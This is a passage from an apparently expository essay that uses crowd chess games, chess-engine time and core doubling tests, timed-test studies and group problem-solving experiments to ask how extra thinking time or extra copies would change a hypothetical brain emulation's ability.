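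Suppose there are 30 possible moves and 5,000 voters. Half of the voters choose at random, and the other half divide equally between two good moves that the advisers recommend. Each good move gets about 1,333 votes, and each bad one gets about 83. Even if nine voters in ten chose at random, each good move would get 400 votes and each bad one 150. In the Kasparov game, 2.4% of the votes on one turn were for illegal moves, and moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got 10%, but neither was enough to win the vote.

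The result is very different if many voters make the same mistake. Suppose that 30% see the best move, 40% prefer an attractive mistake and the rest are split among other moves. In a vote among 5,000, the mistake gets about 2,000 votes and the best move about 1,500, and chance would typically change that gap of 500 by only about 60 votes. The crowd would almost always play the mistake, so it would do worse than a randomly chosen voter, who would play the best move 30% of the time. Adding voters makes that outcome more certain, as it does in Condorcet's theorem when most voters are wrong.

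Anand's and Rozman's games both fit this pattern. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, TarjeiJS quotes Mattson's complaint that the discussion could not cure the voters of "capturing fever". The voters narrowly avoided a mistaken pawn advance on move 16, then played it on move 17.

Voting also works poorly when hardly anyone sees a good move. If each of 5,000 people has one chance in a thousand of spotting it, at least one of them almost certainly will. But only about five people will vote for it, and it will lose unless somebody explains it to the rest. Explanation works well in chess because players can often follow the analysis behind a move they could never have found themselves. Krush's move 10 won its majority this way. In the game against Rozman, a creative pawn move won by 17 votes after both coaches had campaigned for it. But discussion cannot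 help if nobody finds the move. After Kasparov's 35th move, nobody on the crowd's side noticed a knight move that would probably have secured a draw.

The move with the most votes wins even without a majority, so a bad move can win when good moves split the vote. If 35% vote for a mistake and the rest divide 33% to 32% between two good moves, the mistake wins. A run-off between the top two moves would prevent this. In the 1999 game against Kasparov, one move won with 35%. People also don't always vote for the move they think is best. On move 59 of that game, which was already lost, a move that gave away the queen got the most votes, and Microsoft discarded the result because people had voted more than once.

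Voting on one move at a time also makes long plans risky. Suppose a sacrifice works only if the crowd finds the right follow-up on each of the next three moves, and it has an 80% chance of finding each one. It will find all three only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). A single player who has worked out the whole plan doesn't have to win a new vote at every step. This may partly explain why Carlsen found the crowd sound but unadventurous, although the 1999 crowd, which could consult Krush's analysis tree, played much more boldly.

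### Kasparov's brain against five thousand others

Yudkowsky uses the Kasparov game as evidence that human thinking scales badly with the number of people. At 10<sup>14</sup> synapses per brain, 5,000 voters have 5 × 10<sup>17</sup>, which he rounds up to 10<sup>18</sup>. They lost to Kasparov, who had 10<sup>14</sup>. Yudkowsky isn't surprised, because he considers speech an inefficient way to share ideas.

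He anticipates the objection that many of the voters were too weak to contribute much. He answers that this kind of unfairness arises whenever people pool their abilities, because they cannot copy their best player's skill into everyone else.

After the game, Kasparov said he had been reading the crowd's forum throughout. Yudkowsky added a footnote conceding that this weakens the evidence substantially. Kasparov could see which replies the crowd expected and which lines it had overlooked, while the crowd couldn't see his thinking. He also consulted two other players and used chess programs, one of which found the forced checkmate in 28 moves that he announced at the end. The crowd used programs too, so the game was not simply one brain against 5,000.

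A synapse count also leaves out how long people use their synapses. If each of the 5,000 voters thought about a move for five minutes, they spent about 417 hours on it. If Kasparov spent six hours, the crowd did about 70 times as much thinking, not thousands of times as much. These figures are guesses, but Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

By the same count, the roughly 16,000 people who voted on a typical move in 2025 had 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> synapses, and they drew the game. So a crowd linked only by words doesn't have to lose to a champion. But the draw does little to refute Yudkowsky, since 16,000 brains only matched one.

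A single draw also says little about how strong the crowd was. Chess ratings estimate the average score of the weaker player, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, as

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

where D is the difference between the two ratings. The Week in Chess lists Carlsen at 2837. An ordinary grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 0.13 per game against him, which means a draw in one game out of four if the grandmaster never won. Those ratings come from normal chess at normal speed, so the figure is rough, but it shows that the crowd need not have been anywhere near Carlsen's level to draw once. Carlsen had himself drawn with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11 years old. He beat another in 2014, as Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* recounts. And today's chess programs are far stronger than any human, so a few players who secretly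 consulted one could have improved the crowd's play a great deal.

These games have a more basic limitation as evidence about the laboratory's copied brains, because they involved adding thousands of mostly weaker players, not 5,000 copies of Kasparov. The copies would gain little from a vote, but they could divide the lines of analysis among themselves, and each could judge what the others found.

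### Was the crowd better than its best member?

The crowd of 1999 played far better than its typical member. After 50 moves against the world champion, it had reached a position that was a draw with best play. Steven put the median rating of American tournament players at only 1000 to 1100, and many of the voters had presumably never played in a tournament.

Nielsen goes much further. He claims that the crowd was stronger than any of its members, and arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. Yudkowsky also thinks it played far above the level of its best individuals. Some of the moves support them. On move 19, for example, the forum found a flaw in the analysis of a club of Russian grandmasters and chose a different move, which the amateurs could not have done if they had only been following experts.

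Steven disagreed. He credited the good play to Krush and Khalifman and thought that the thousands of others mattered only because they followed the advice. He estimated that Kasparov was rated 300 to 400 points above Krush but only about 150 above Khalifman. By the rating formula, Khalifman alone would score about 0.3 per game against Kasparov, and having a day for each move should help the weaker side. Steven guessed that three grandmasters rated 2500, analysing together at that pace, would be favourites to beat Kasparov. If he is right, a small team of experts could have done at least as well as the thousands of players, who lost a hard-fought game. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions and a fair number had made significant ones, all of which passed through Krush.

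Later games make Nielsen's claim look less likely to hold for crowds in general. Chess.com's *World Champ Draws Match vs World* covers an earlier game in which Anand, while playing several opponents at once, drew with more than 5,000 voters. The article rated such crowds above 2650, the level of a strong grandmaster. But Rozman, who checkmated the largest crowd of all, is an international master, the title below grandmaster. A typical rating for that title is about 2400, and a player at that level would average only about 0.19 points per game against an opponent rated 2650. Both of that crowd's official advisers held lower titles than Rozman.

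Polgar's opponents did even worse. In *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*, TarjeiJS quotes her as saying that a crowd's strength is difficult to rate, and that players rated up to 2100, and sometimes higher, can make the opening mistake that lost the crowd this game.

We cannot tell how much the crowd contributed, as opposed to its best players, from a handful of games with different opponents and advisers. We would need a series of games in which the same advisers faced the same champion, sometimes with a crowd and sometimes without, and the champion could not read the forum.

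## More thinking time for one player or one test-taker

The crowd games could not show how much of the play came from the crowd as a whole and how much from its best players. Giving a single player more time avoids that problem, because only the time for each move changes. In a game with a clock, thinking for twice as long is nearly equivalent to thinking twice as fast, so these experiments are the closest anyone can get to running the laboratory's emulation at double speed.

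### How chess ratings work

The Elo system, which was used to rate Carlsen's draw with the crowd, converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected average score. A 70-point lead gives about 0.6, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91. Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes a 400-point lead as making a player ten times as likely to win as the opponent.

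Ratings only compare players with each other. The scale has no natural zero and no mark for perfect play, so a player who gains 50 points gets better results against the same opponents but has not gained a fixed amount of skill.

### Doubling a chess engine's time

Chess programs, or engines, make good subjects because testers can play thousands of games between two copies of one program, giving one copy twice as long to think. An engine tries out sequences of moves and replies, then picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. With more time, it looks further ahead.

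An old rule of thumb put the value of each doubling at 50 to 70 points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* calls the figure of 70 "forum wisdom" and shows that a single number fits poorly. The test started with the engine Stockfish 8 examining 17.5 million positions per move and halved that number twelve times. The first halving lowered the engine's rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The drops in between were uneven, partly because some matches had only 100 games.

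The computer-chess site rebel13.nl ran a larger test in 2021, with eleven engines and four doublings each, starting from one second per move. Four of the engines show the pattern:

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | +52 | +43 | +35 | +24 |
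| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |

The strongest engines gained the least, and for most engines each doubling added less than the one before. Fruit, the weakest of these four, gained almost as much from the last doubling as from the first.

The gain from doubling thinking time also shrinks in slower games. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, doubling Stockfish 9's time was worth 109 points when the engine started with 15 seconds for 40 moves and 45 points when it started with 20 minutes, though the 20-minute match had only 100 games.

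Results from internet forums agree, for what they are worth. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum member tested the engine Komodo 9.3 over eight doublings, and the gain fell from 144 points for the first to 51 for the last. Kai, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, another forum post, proposed a formula for an earlier version of Komodo. If the engine has t seconds per move, doubling its time adds 107 × t<sup>−0.2</sup> points. Each doubling is then worth 0.87 times as much as the last, and the whole endless series adds up to

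$$\frac{107}{1 - 0.87} \approx 820$$

Even with unlimited time, the engine would be only about 820 points stronger than it is at one second per move. Kai called this speculation, and it depends on a curve continuing far beyond the games anyone has played.

### Why the best engines gain so little

The gains could be shrinking because longer searches no longer find better moves, or because better moves no longer change the result. Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player who makes no serious mistakes cannot lose, however long the opponent thinks.

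Draws also limit how large a rating lead the formula can give. In the match between eight and sixteen seconds, Stockfish 14 drew with itself in 89.2% of games. If the copy with more time had won all the others, it would have scored 55.4%, a lead of 38 points. It scored 53.4%, a lead of 24 points. If 98% of games ended in draws, the largest possible lead would be 7 points. A forum member in *Doubling of time control* guessed that once Komodo reached a rating of 3700 to 3800, it would draw every game against itself and gain nothing from doubling its time.

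Testers can reduce this problem by starting from openings that favour one side. The weaker engine must then defend bad positions accurately, and fewer pairs of games end level. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, compares Stockfish 17 from 2024 with Stockfish 14 from 2021. With one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, Stockfish 17 led by 72 points from ordinary openings and by 164 from lopsided ones. The difference in ability was the same in both tests, but draws reduced the measured lead by more than half in the first.

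The effect also appears on rating lists. Computer Chess Index (2026) puts Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, 395 points above Stockfish 11 from 2020 at the list's shortest time control, but only 225 points above it at the longest. A gain of 24 points from doubling the thinking time therefore shows that the extra seconds rarely turned a draw into a win, but not that they were almost useless.

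### Twice the time or twice the cores

A processor core carries out one sequence of instructions at a time, so doubling an engine's cores is like giving the laboratory a second copy of its emulation. Stockfish's cores all search the same position and store their results in a table that every core can read.

The Stockfish project tested eight cores against one, with one minute per game for each side, and the eight cores led by 179 points. One core with eight times as long led by 218 points, so eight cores achieved about 82% of the gain from eight times the time. In a direct match with less time per game, eight cores lost by 66 points to one core with eight times as long.

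With only two cores, the difference between doubling the time and doubling the cores is very small. A forum test called *Stockfish 8* matched one core with double time against two cores with normal time. Over 3,000 games the single core won by 51% to 49%, a lead of about 6 rating points. Doubling the time was worth about 90 points.

An engine wastes more work when it runs on many cores. In *Useful data*, 64 cores had to examine about twice as many positions in total as a single core to play equally well. The waste shrank as the engine got longer to think, and the project's extrapolation suggests that even 300 cores might be 80% efficient in long tournament games, though this takes what the project calls a "leap of faith".

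Some forum members are less optimistic. One in *Calculate Elo increased based on having 8, 16 or 32 cores ?* says that the benefit drops sharply beyond 16 cores, but the evidence comes from very fast games with older engines. A post in *Elo gain by core doubling* points out that such results can combine two effects: the added cores may not make the search much faster, and a faster search may not make the engine much stronger. Only the first is a disadvantage of adding cores instead of thinking time.

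These results probably overstate what two emulated people could do. The cores can use each other's findings immediately, whereas two copies of a person would have to explain their analysis to each other. Chess analysis is also easy to divide, because one core can examine a knight move while another examines a pawn move.

### Blitz and slow chess

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) cites five earlier studies in which human players, both experts and novices, also tended to make better moves when they had more time. In one of them, from 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess engine to find the blunders of 23 grandmasters. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in rapid games than in slow games.

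More time has much less effect on how players rank against each other. In another of the five studies, from 2004, Bruce Burns looked at blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, although blitz allows less than 5% of the normal time. Most of the difference between strong and weak players is already present in the first few seconds of looking at a position.

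*Fair time handicaps*, a blog post on the chess website Lichess, estimates how much having less time weakens a player, in rating points. Players in the site's tournaments can choose to give up half their time before a game. The blogger compared the results of tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did so with the results expected from the players' ratings. Halving a player's time was equivalent to lowering their rating by 155 points in five-minute games, 168 in three-minute games and 293 in one-minute games.

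These losses are larger than those of the best engines, but not all of them come from thinking less. A player with 30 seconds for a whole game may run out of time just making the moves. The players also chose when to take the handicap, perhaps against opponents they expected to beat anyway.

### When more thought finds a better move

Extra time can only help in positions where thinking would change the choice of move. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues picked two positions that each came up more than 12,000 times in online games. In one, the move that looked best at first was still best after a deep search. In the other, the move that looked best at first was a mistake that lowered the player's winning chances by about 15 percentage points.

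Players with more time chose better moves only in the second position, and even there the improvement levelled off after the shortest time limits. Weaker players gained the most, because stronger players already found good moves in the fastest games. Two positions are a very small sample, but the result explains how extra thinking time can seem valuable in one study and useless in another.

Russek and colleagues examined over 12 million chess games. For each position, they compared the moves Stockfish chose after a very shallow search and after a deep one. They measured how much thinking could help by the difference in winning chances between the two moves. In one of their examples, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen, but the deep search reveals that this allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate.

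Players thought longer when thinking could help more. When more thought could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points rather than zero, they spent about 0.67 seconds more per move in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds more in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time more, though the difference was modest. Players also spent longer when several moves looked about equally good, even if their first choice turned out to be right, since they could not have known that in advance.

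Whether extra thinking time is worthwhile depends on how much time the player has left. Russek and colleagues used the win rates of real players to work out how much each second spent thinking lowered the chance of winning through lost time. Using ten seconds lowered it only a little when a player had minutes left, and much more when time was nearly up. Players broadly made a sensible trade-off between better moves and remaining time, although they adjusted less to the time left in a particular game than they should have, according to the calculation. An emulation running at double speed would face an easier trade-off, since the same thinking would use half as much time on its clock.

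### Planning further ahead without playing better

More thought doesn't always produce better play, even where a good plan would help. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. Thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move against computer opponents.

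The researchers couldn't observe directly how far ahead people planned, so they fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by the patterns on the board, such as three pieces in a row with a free square beside them, and then searches ahead. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the fitted model finds.

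With more time per move, people planned further ahead but did not play measurably better. The model suggests that they also overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead. For example, a player might work out a sequence of five moves but miss that the opponent already has three in a row.

This explanation is tentative because it comes from the same model used to measure planning. In an earlier test without time pressure, the model predicted about 41% of people's moves, which is far better than chance. Thirty players may also have been too few to reveal a small improvement in strength, and a result for 20 seconds doesn't show that an hour would be useless.

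Practice helped players more than extra time did. In another experiment, thirty people played five sessions over several days and improved by about 90 rating points, even though they played faster in the later sessions. The researchers attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Practice taught the players to do more with each second, which extra time did not do.

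### Tests with and without a clock

Psychologists faced the same problem when they designed intelligence tests. If one person answers 30 questions in half an hour and another answers 20, the second may be less able or only slower. In 1937 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed separating ability from speed. He defined a person's ability at a kind of task as the level of difficulty at which that person would have a 50% chance of success, given unlimited time. Speed is how quickly the person gets through tasks within that level. Thurstone's definition of ability is close to the third yardstick for the laboratory's emulation, the hardest problem it can solve with unlimited time.

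Suppose a test has 40 questions, ordered from easiest to hardest. Ann answers one per minute but can solve only the first 24. Ben takes two minutes per question but can solve the first 36.

| Time allowed | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 20 | 10 |
| 40 minutes | 24 | 20 |
| 80 minutes | 24 | 36 |

Ann leads for the first 48 minutes of the test, and then Ben overtakes her. At double speed, Ann would reach question 24 in twelve minutes and stop there. At double speed, Ben would keep level with a normal-speed Ann for the first 24 questions and then move ahead of her.

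In practice, speed and level usually go together, so a time limit changes people's ranking less than it does in this example. In 2006 Ronald Hamel and Verena Schmittmann compared psychology students' scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a visual-pattern reasoning test, with a 20-minute limit and with no limit. The two scores correlated at 0.74. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 77 out of 100 pairs of students would be in the same order both times, and the other 23 would swap. The time limit would not cause all of these swaps, because some pairs change places whenever people take a test twice.

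Extra time in examinations often raises scores only slightly. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman and colleagues reported an experiment with the Graduate Record Examinations, which many American universities have used for graduate admissions. They gave some volunteers 50% more time on an additional section of the test, which raised scores by about seven points on a scale from 200 to 800. More time would have fixed other mistakes, so most of the questions these volunteers got wrong must have been too hard for them or have contained traps they didn't notice.

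That result depends as much on how tight the original limit was as on the person who took the test. If the limit was very tight, doubling the time would raise scores a lot, because people would have left blank some questions they could easily answer.

### Ten times the time against a better player

Whether a weaker player can match a stronger one by thinking ten times as long can depend on the length of the game. The Stockfish project found that Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in games of about ten seconds per side, but about 16 times as long in one-minute games. Ten times as long would therefore be enough in the shorter games but not in the longer ones, where the newer version gained more from the extra time.

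When the gap is wider, a player given ten times as long still loses badly. Fruit 2.1 is about 800 rating points weaker than Stockfish 11, and each doubling of its thinking time adds about 118 points. Ten times as long is 3.3 doublings, which would add about 390 points. Fruit would still be some 410 points behind and would score about 0.09 per game. It would need about 110 times as long to match Stockfish, if every doubling kept adding 118 points. These estimates are probably too favorable to Fruit, because the 118-point figure comes from games it played against itself.

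Among human players, the effect of thinking time depends heavily on how fast the game is. The Lichess blogger estimated that giving a player a quarter of the time in a four-minute game lowers their playing strength by about 343 rating points. The blogger and four friends tried handicaps based on this model, and the higher-rated players scored 10½ points in 20 games, almost half. The blogger acknowledges that this is far too few games to prove anything.

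A time handicap should matter less in slow games, because the stronger player still has enough time to play well. If each doubling of thinking time were worth 50 rating points, ten times as much time would add 166. A player who started 300 points behind would score about 0.32 per game. If each doubling were worth 100 points, the same player would be slightly ahead. But a beginner facing a grandmaster might start 1,500 points behind. To draw level with ten times the time, the beginner would need about 450 points per doubling, which is far more than any measured gain for people or for modern engines at normal speeds.

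### What stops people from gaining more

People get tired, so the fifth hour of thought is usually less productive than the first. Running an emulation faster wouldn't remove this limit, because the emulation would tire after the same number of its own hours. The laboratory could restore a copy saved when the emulation was rested, but that copy wouldn't remember the work done since and would have to read the notes.

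People can also hold only a few things in mind at once. A chess player who analyses a long line may forget the position at the start of it, or work through the same line twice. Engines have a similar problem if testers restrict their memory. When the Stockfish project cut the shared table from 64 megabytes to one, the engine lost about 48 points in one-minute games and about 94 in four-minute games. Extra time helped less when the engine didn't have enough memory to keep its results. People can write things down, as the crowd did in 1999 with Krush's analysis tree, but tournament rules forbid notes and most timed tests leave little time for them.

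The limit that is hardest to notice is failing to think of an option at all. In 2008 Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave strong chess players a position with a familiar way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. Many found the familiar solution and then said they were looking for a better one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Thinking for longer, or at double speed, would have helped only if they had started to look elsewhere.

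## People solving problems in groups and teams

An extra hour is of little use to somebody who never thinks of the right approach, but another person might think of it immediately. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, and the individuals in 5 of 63. Shaw attributed the difference to the discussion within the groups.

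### One able member

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, offered a simpler explanation. Four people are more likely than one to include somebody who can solve the puzzle. If that person always speaks up and the others always agree, the group's chance of success is just the chance of at least one success in four independent tries. They worked out this prediction from the success rate of Shaw's individuals:

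| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Predicted for groups of four | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Moving a stack of three discs | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

On the husbands and discs puzzles, the groups did slightly better than the model predicted, but chance could easily explain the difference. Lorge and Solomon had reason to reject the model only on the missionaries puzzle. Shaw's data could not show much more than that, because they covered five groups, two of which solved every puzzle and two of which solved none.

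The prediction is still a useful benchmark, because a group that falls below it has probably failed to use a member's correct answer. Hoppe later used it as a baseline in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, since it shows how well groups would do if discussion gave no help.

Lorge and Solomon also explained how a group might solve a puzzle that none of its members could solve alone. Suppose the puzzle has two stages, and one member can do the first while another can do the second. In the husbands puzzle, for example, a person must first realise that the boat should carry only one couple, although it has room for three people, and then work through the crossings. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, 61% of groups of four will solve the puzzle. This includes 13% of all groups that succeed even though no member could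 have solved the whole puzzle alone.

Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the close match with the observed 60% proves little. Shaw's notes on mistakes are better evidence. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of this puzzle wrong, but none of the groups did. A group can outperform individuals without any member becoming cleverer, as long as the members get stuck at different steps.

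### Potential and process loss

Real groups often fail to use what their members know. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner put this as a subtraction: a group's actual performance equals its potential performance minus its process loss. The potential is what the group would achieve if it made the best possible use of its members' abilities, and it depends on the kind of task:

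| Kind of task | What decides the result | Example | Effect of another member on the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunctive | The best member | Solving a riddle | Raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Conjunctive | The worst member | Climbing a mountain roped together | Lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
| Additive | The sum of all contributions | Shovelling snow | Raises it by what the new member can do |

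In a conjunctive task, where every member must succeed, adding people lowers the group's chance of success even if nobody wastes effort. Suppose a convoy arrives on time only if every driver finds the way, and each driver independently has a 90% chance of finding it. A single driver arrives on time 90% of the time, but a convoy of ten does so only about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35).

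Process loss is easy to see in additive tasks. In the late nineteenth century the French engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope, and found that groups of eight pulled with about half the total force their members produced when pulling alone. Some of the loss came from poor timing, and some came from people making less effort when others were pulling too.

A group can beat its best member under Steiner's formula, which subtracts process loss from the group's potential. In Lorge and Solomon's two-stage puzzle, the group's potential is higher than what its best member could do alone, because the members can each supply a different part. The group beats its best member if the process loss is smaller than that difference.

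### Brainstorming

In 1957 the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that people think up twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. He recommended brainstorming, in which a group produces as many ideas as it can and nobody may criticise them. Psychologists tested his claim by comparing four people working together with four people working separately. They combined the separate lists and counted duplicated ideas once.

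In *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) listed 22 experiments that compared people brainstorming together with the same number working apart. The people working apart produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference all used pairs. In the first of Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments, 48 schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected the researchers to judge them individually, four boys in a room produced an average of 32 different ideas, while four working apart produced a combined average of 84. The average quality was about the same, so the boys working apart also produced more good ideas, 13 compared with 3.

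On these numbers, the extra people in the room added little. Four boys working apart had 84 different ideas between them, so each had at least 21 on average. Four boys in a room therefore produced at most about one and a half times as many ideas as one boy alone.

People in a group might be lazy because others will do the work, or embarrassed about what the others will think. Diehl and Stroebe found some evidence for laziness. When they told the boys that they would judge only the combined output, the number of ideas fell by about a quarter, both in groups and apart, but the gap between the two remained. Embarrassment did not explain the gap either. In a second experiment, 36 students working alone produced far fewer ideas when they thought judges or other students would assess them. If people in groups were already embarrassed, expecting to be assessed should have hurt individuals more than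 groups, but a third experiment, with 64 students, did not clearly show this.

The remaining suspect was waiting to speak. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms with microphones and a set of lights that showed when somebody else was talking. Some students could speak only when nobody else was speaking, while others could ignore the lights. Sixty students took part, which made three groups of four in each condition:

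| Condition | Average number of ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 56 |
| Apart, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Apart, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Apart, lights on but free to speak | 103 |
| Apart, no lights | 106 |

Having to wait for a turn to speak roughly halved the number of ideas students produced, even when they couldn't hear what anyone else said. The groups in one room talked for only 73% of the session, so they had not run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can remember only a few ideas at once, so holding on to one while waiting makes it harder to think of the next. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*, a review of three decades of this research, also treats turn-taking as the main cause of the loss.

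People in a conversation have to take turns speaking, so the group loses much of its capacity to work in parallel. They can avoid much of this loss by writing down their ideas separately and sharing them afterwards.

### Letters and numbers

Talking helps more when members need to reason together. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) gave 760 students a code to break, either alone or in groups of two to five. Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the students proposed a sum in letters and received the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

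Adding all ten letters reveals more than a simple sum such as A + B. The digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45, so the answer has two letters, the first standing for 4 and the second for 5. Few people would think of this immediately, but anyone who hears it can see that it works.

The researchers compared each group with the best of the same number of individuals, which is a harder test than comparing it with an average person. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best individual and proposed more complex sums. Pairs did no better than two separate people, as Scientific American reported. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, so the researchers called three-person groups "a more efficient use of human and logistic resources" (quoted in The Psychologist). *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found a similar advantage for groups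 of three on arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

The groups needed fewer trials, so they learned the code from less evidence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, that made a group of three more intelligent on this task than its best member, not just more productive. The experiment doesn't show whether one student could have done as well by thinking three times as long before each trial.

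The advantage of groups depends on the problem. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* describes earlier experiments in which groups had to find a rule that explained the evidence. With more time and evidence, the groups matched the best individuals but did not beat them. They proposed hypotheses that no member had proposed alone, but very few of these were correct. Several rules can fit the same evidence, so a member who has the right one may not be able to prove it, whereas in the letters problem members can settle most disagreements with simple arithmetic.

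Groups can sometimes make a question easier to check by dividing it up. ScienceAlert describes a study led by the neuroscientist Federico Barrera-Lemarchand, in which groups gave better numerical estimates when they worked through a problem together than when they pooled their first guesses. Stafford writes in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that the researchers told some groups to split each question into smaller estimates and others to share their initial answers. The groups that split the question made smaller errors, by 0.26 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a group that split the question would beat one that shared its answers in about 57% of comparisons. Individuals who split the question on their own did not get the same benefit.

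### Is there such a thing as an intelligent group?

If intelligence means doing well across many kinds of task, being good at one puzzle isn't enough to make a group intelligent. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, the single score that accounts for as much as possible (typically 30% to 50%) of the differences between people across all the tests.

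*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. In its studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. A single factor accounted for 43% of the differences between 40 groups in one study and 44% of those between 152 groups in another. In the smaller study, the factor also predicted how well a group played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52.

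A group's score on the factor correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between groups) and with the intelligence of its most intelligent member (0.19). Groups tended to score higher if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41), though the researchers measured talking in only some of the groups.

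Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the evidence and found it insufficient to establish a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the idea in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. One difficulty is that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If a few groups are bored and make little effort, they will do badly at every task, and that alone will make scores on different tasks correlate.

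Other researchers disagreed about how much the members' intelligence matters. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking made no difference. Barlow concluded in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that the performance of online groups depends more on the task and how members communicate than on how intelligent they are. Evidence for a general factor seems stronger for well-structured tasks than for open-ended ones.

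The largest collection of data supports the original finding. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check.

Even if a general factor is real, it would only measure how groups compare with each other. It would not show that a group is more intelligent than its members, or that doubling a group's size makes it more intelligent. The most useful finding for the laboratory is that groups with equally able members can perform very differently, so the same number of copies could do well or badly depending on how they worked together.

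### A second guess from the same person

Most group experiments compare people with other people. In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler came closer to comparing more time with more minds. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, some immediately and others three weeks later.

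Averaging a person's two guesses gave a better answer than either guess alone. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Belgium and got the same basic result. The errors in this table are averages of squared errors, so large mistakes count heavily:

| Experiment | Second guess | People | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction |
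|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | At once | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | At once | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% |

Vul and Pashler estimated that a second guess made immediately was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and one made three weeks later about a third as much. The benefit of waiting is less certain than the benefit of averaging. In the Belgian experiment, waiting did not significantly increase how much the average improved on the first guess, but it did increase how much the average improved on the second guess, which was less accurate than the first.

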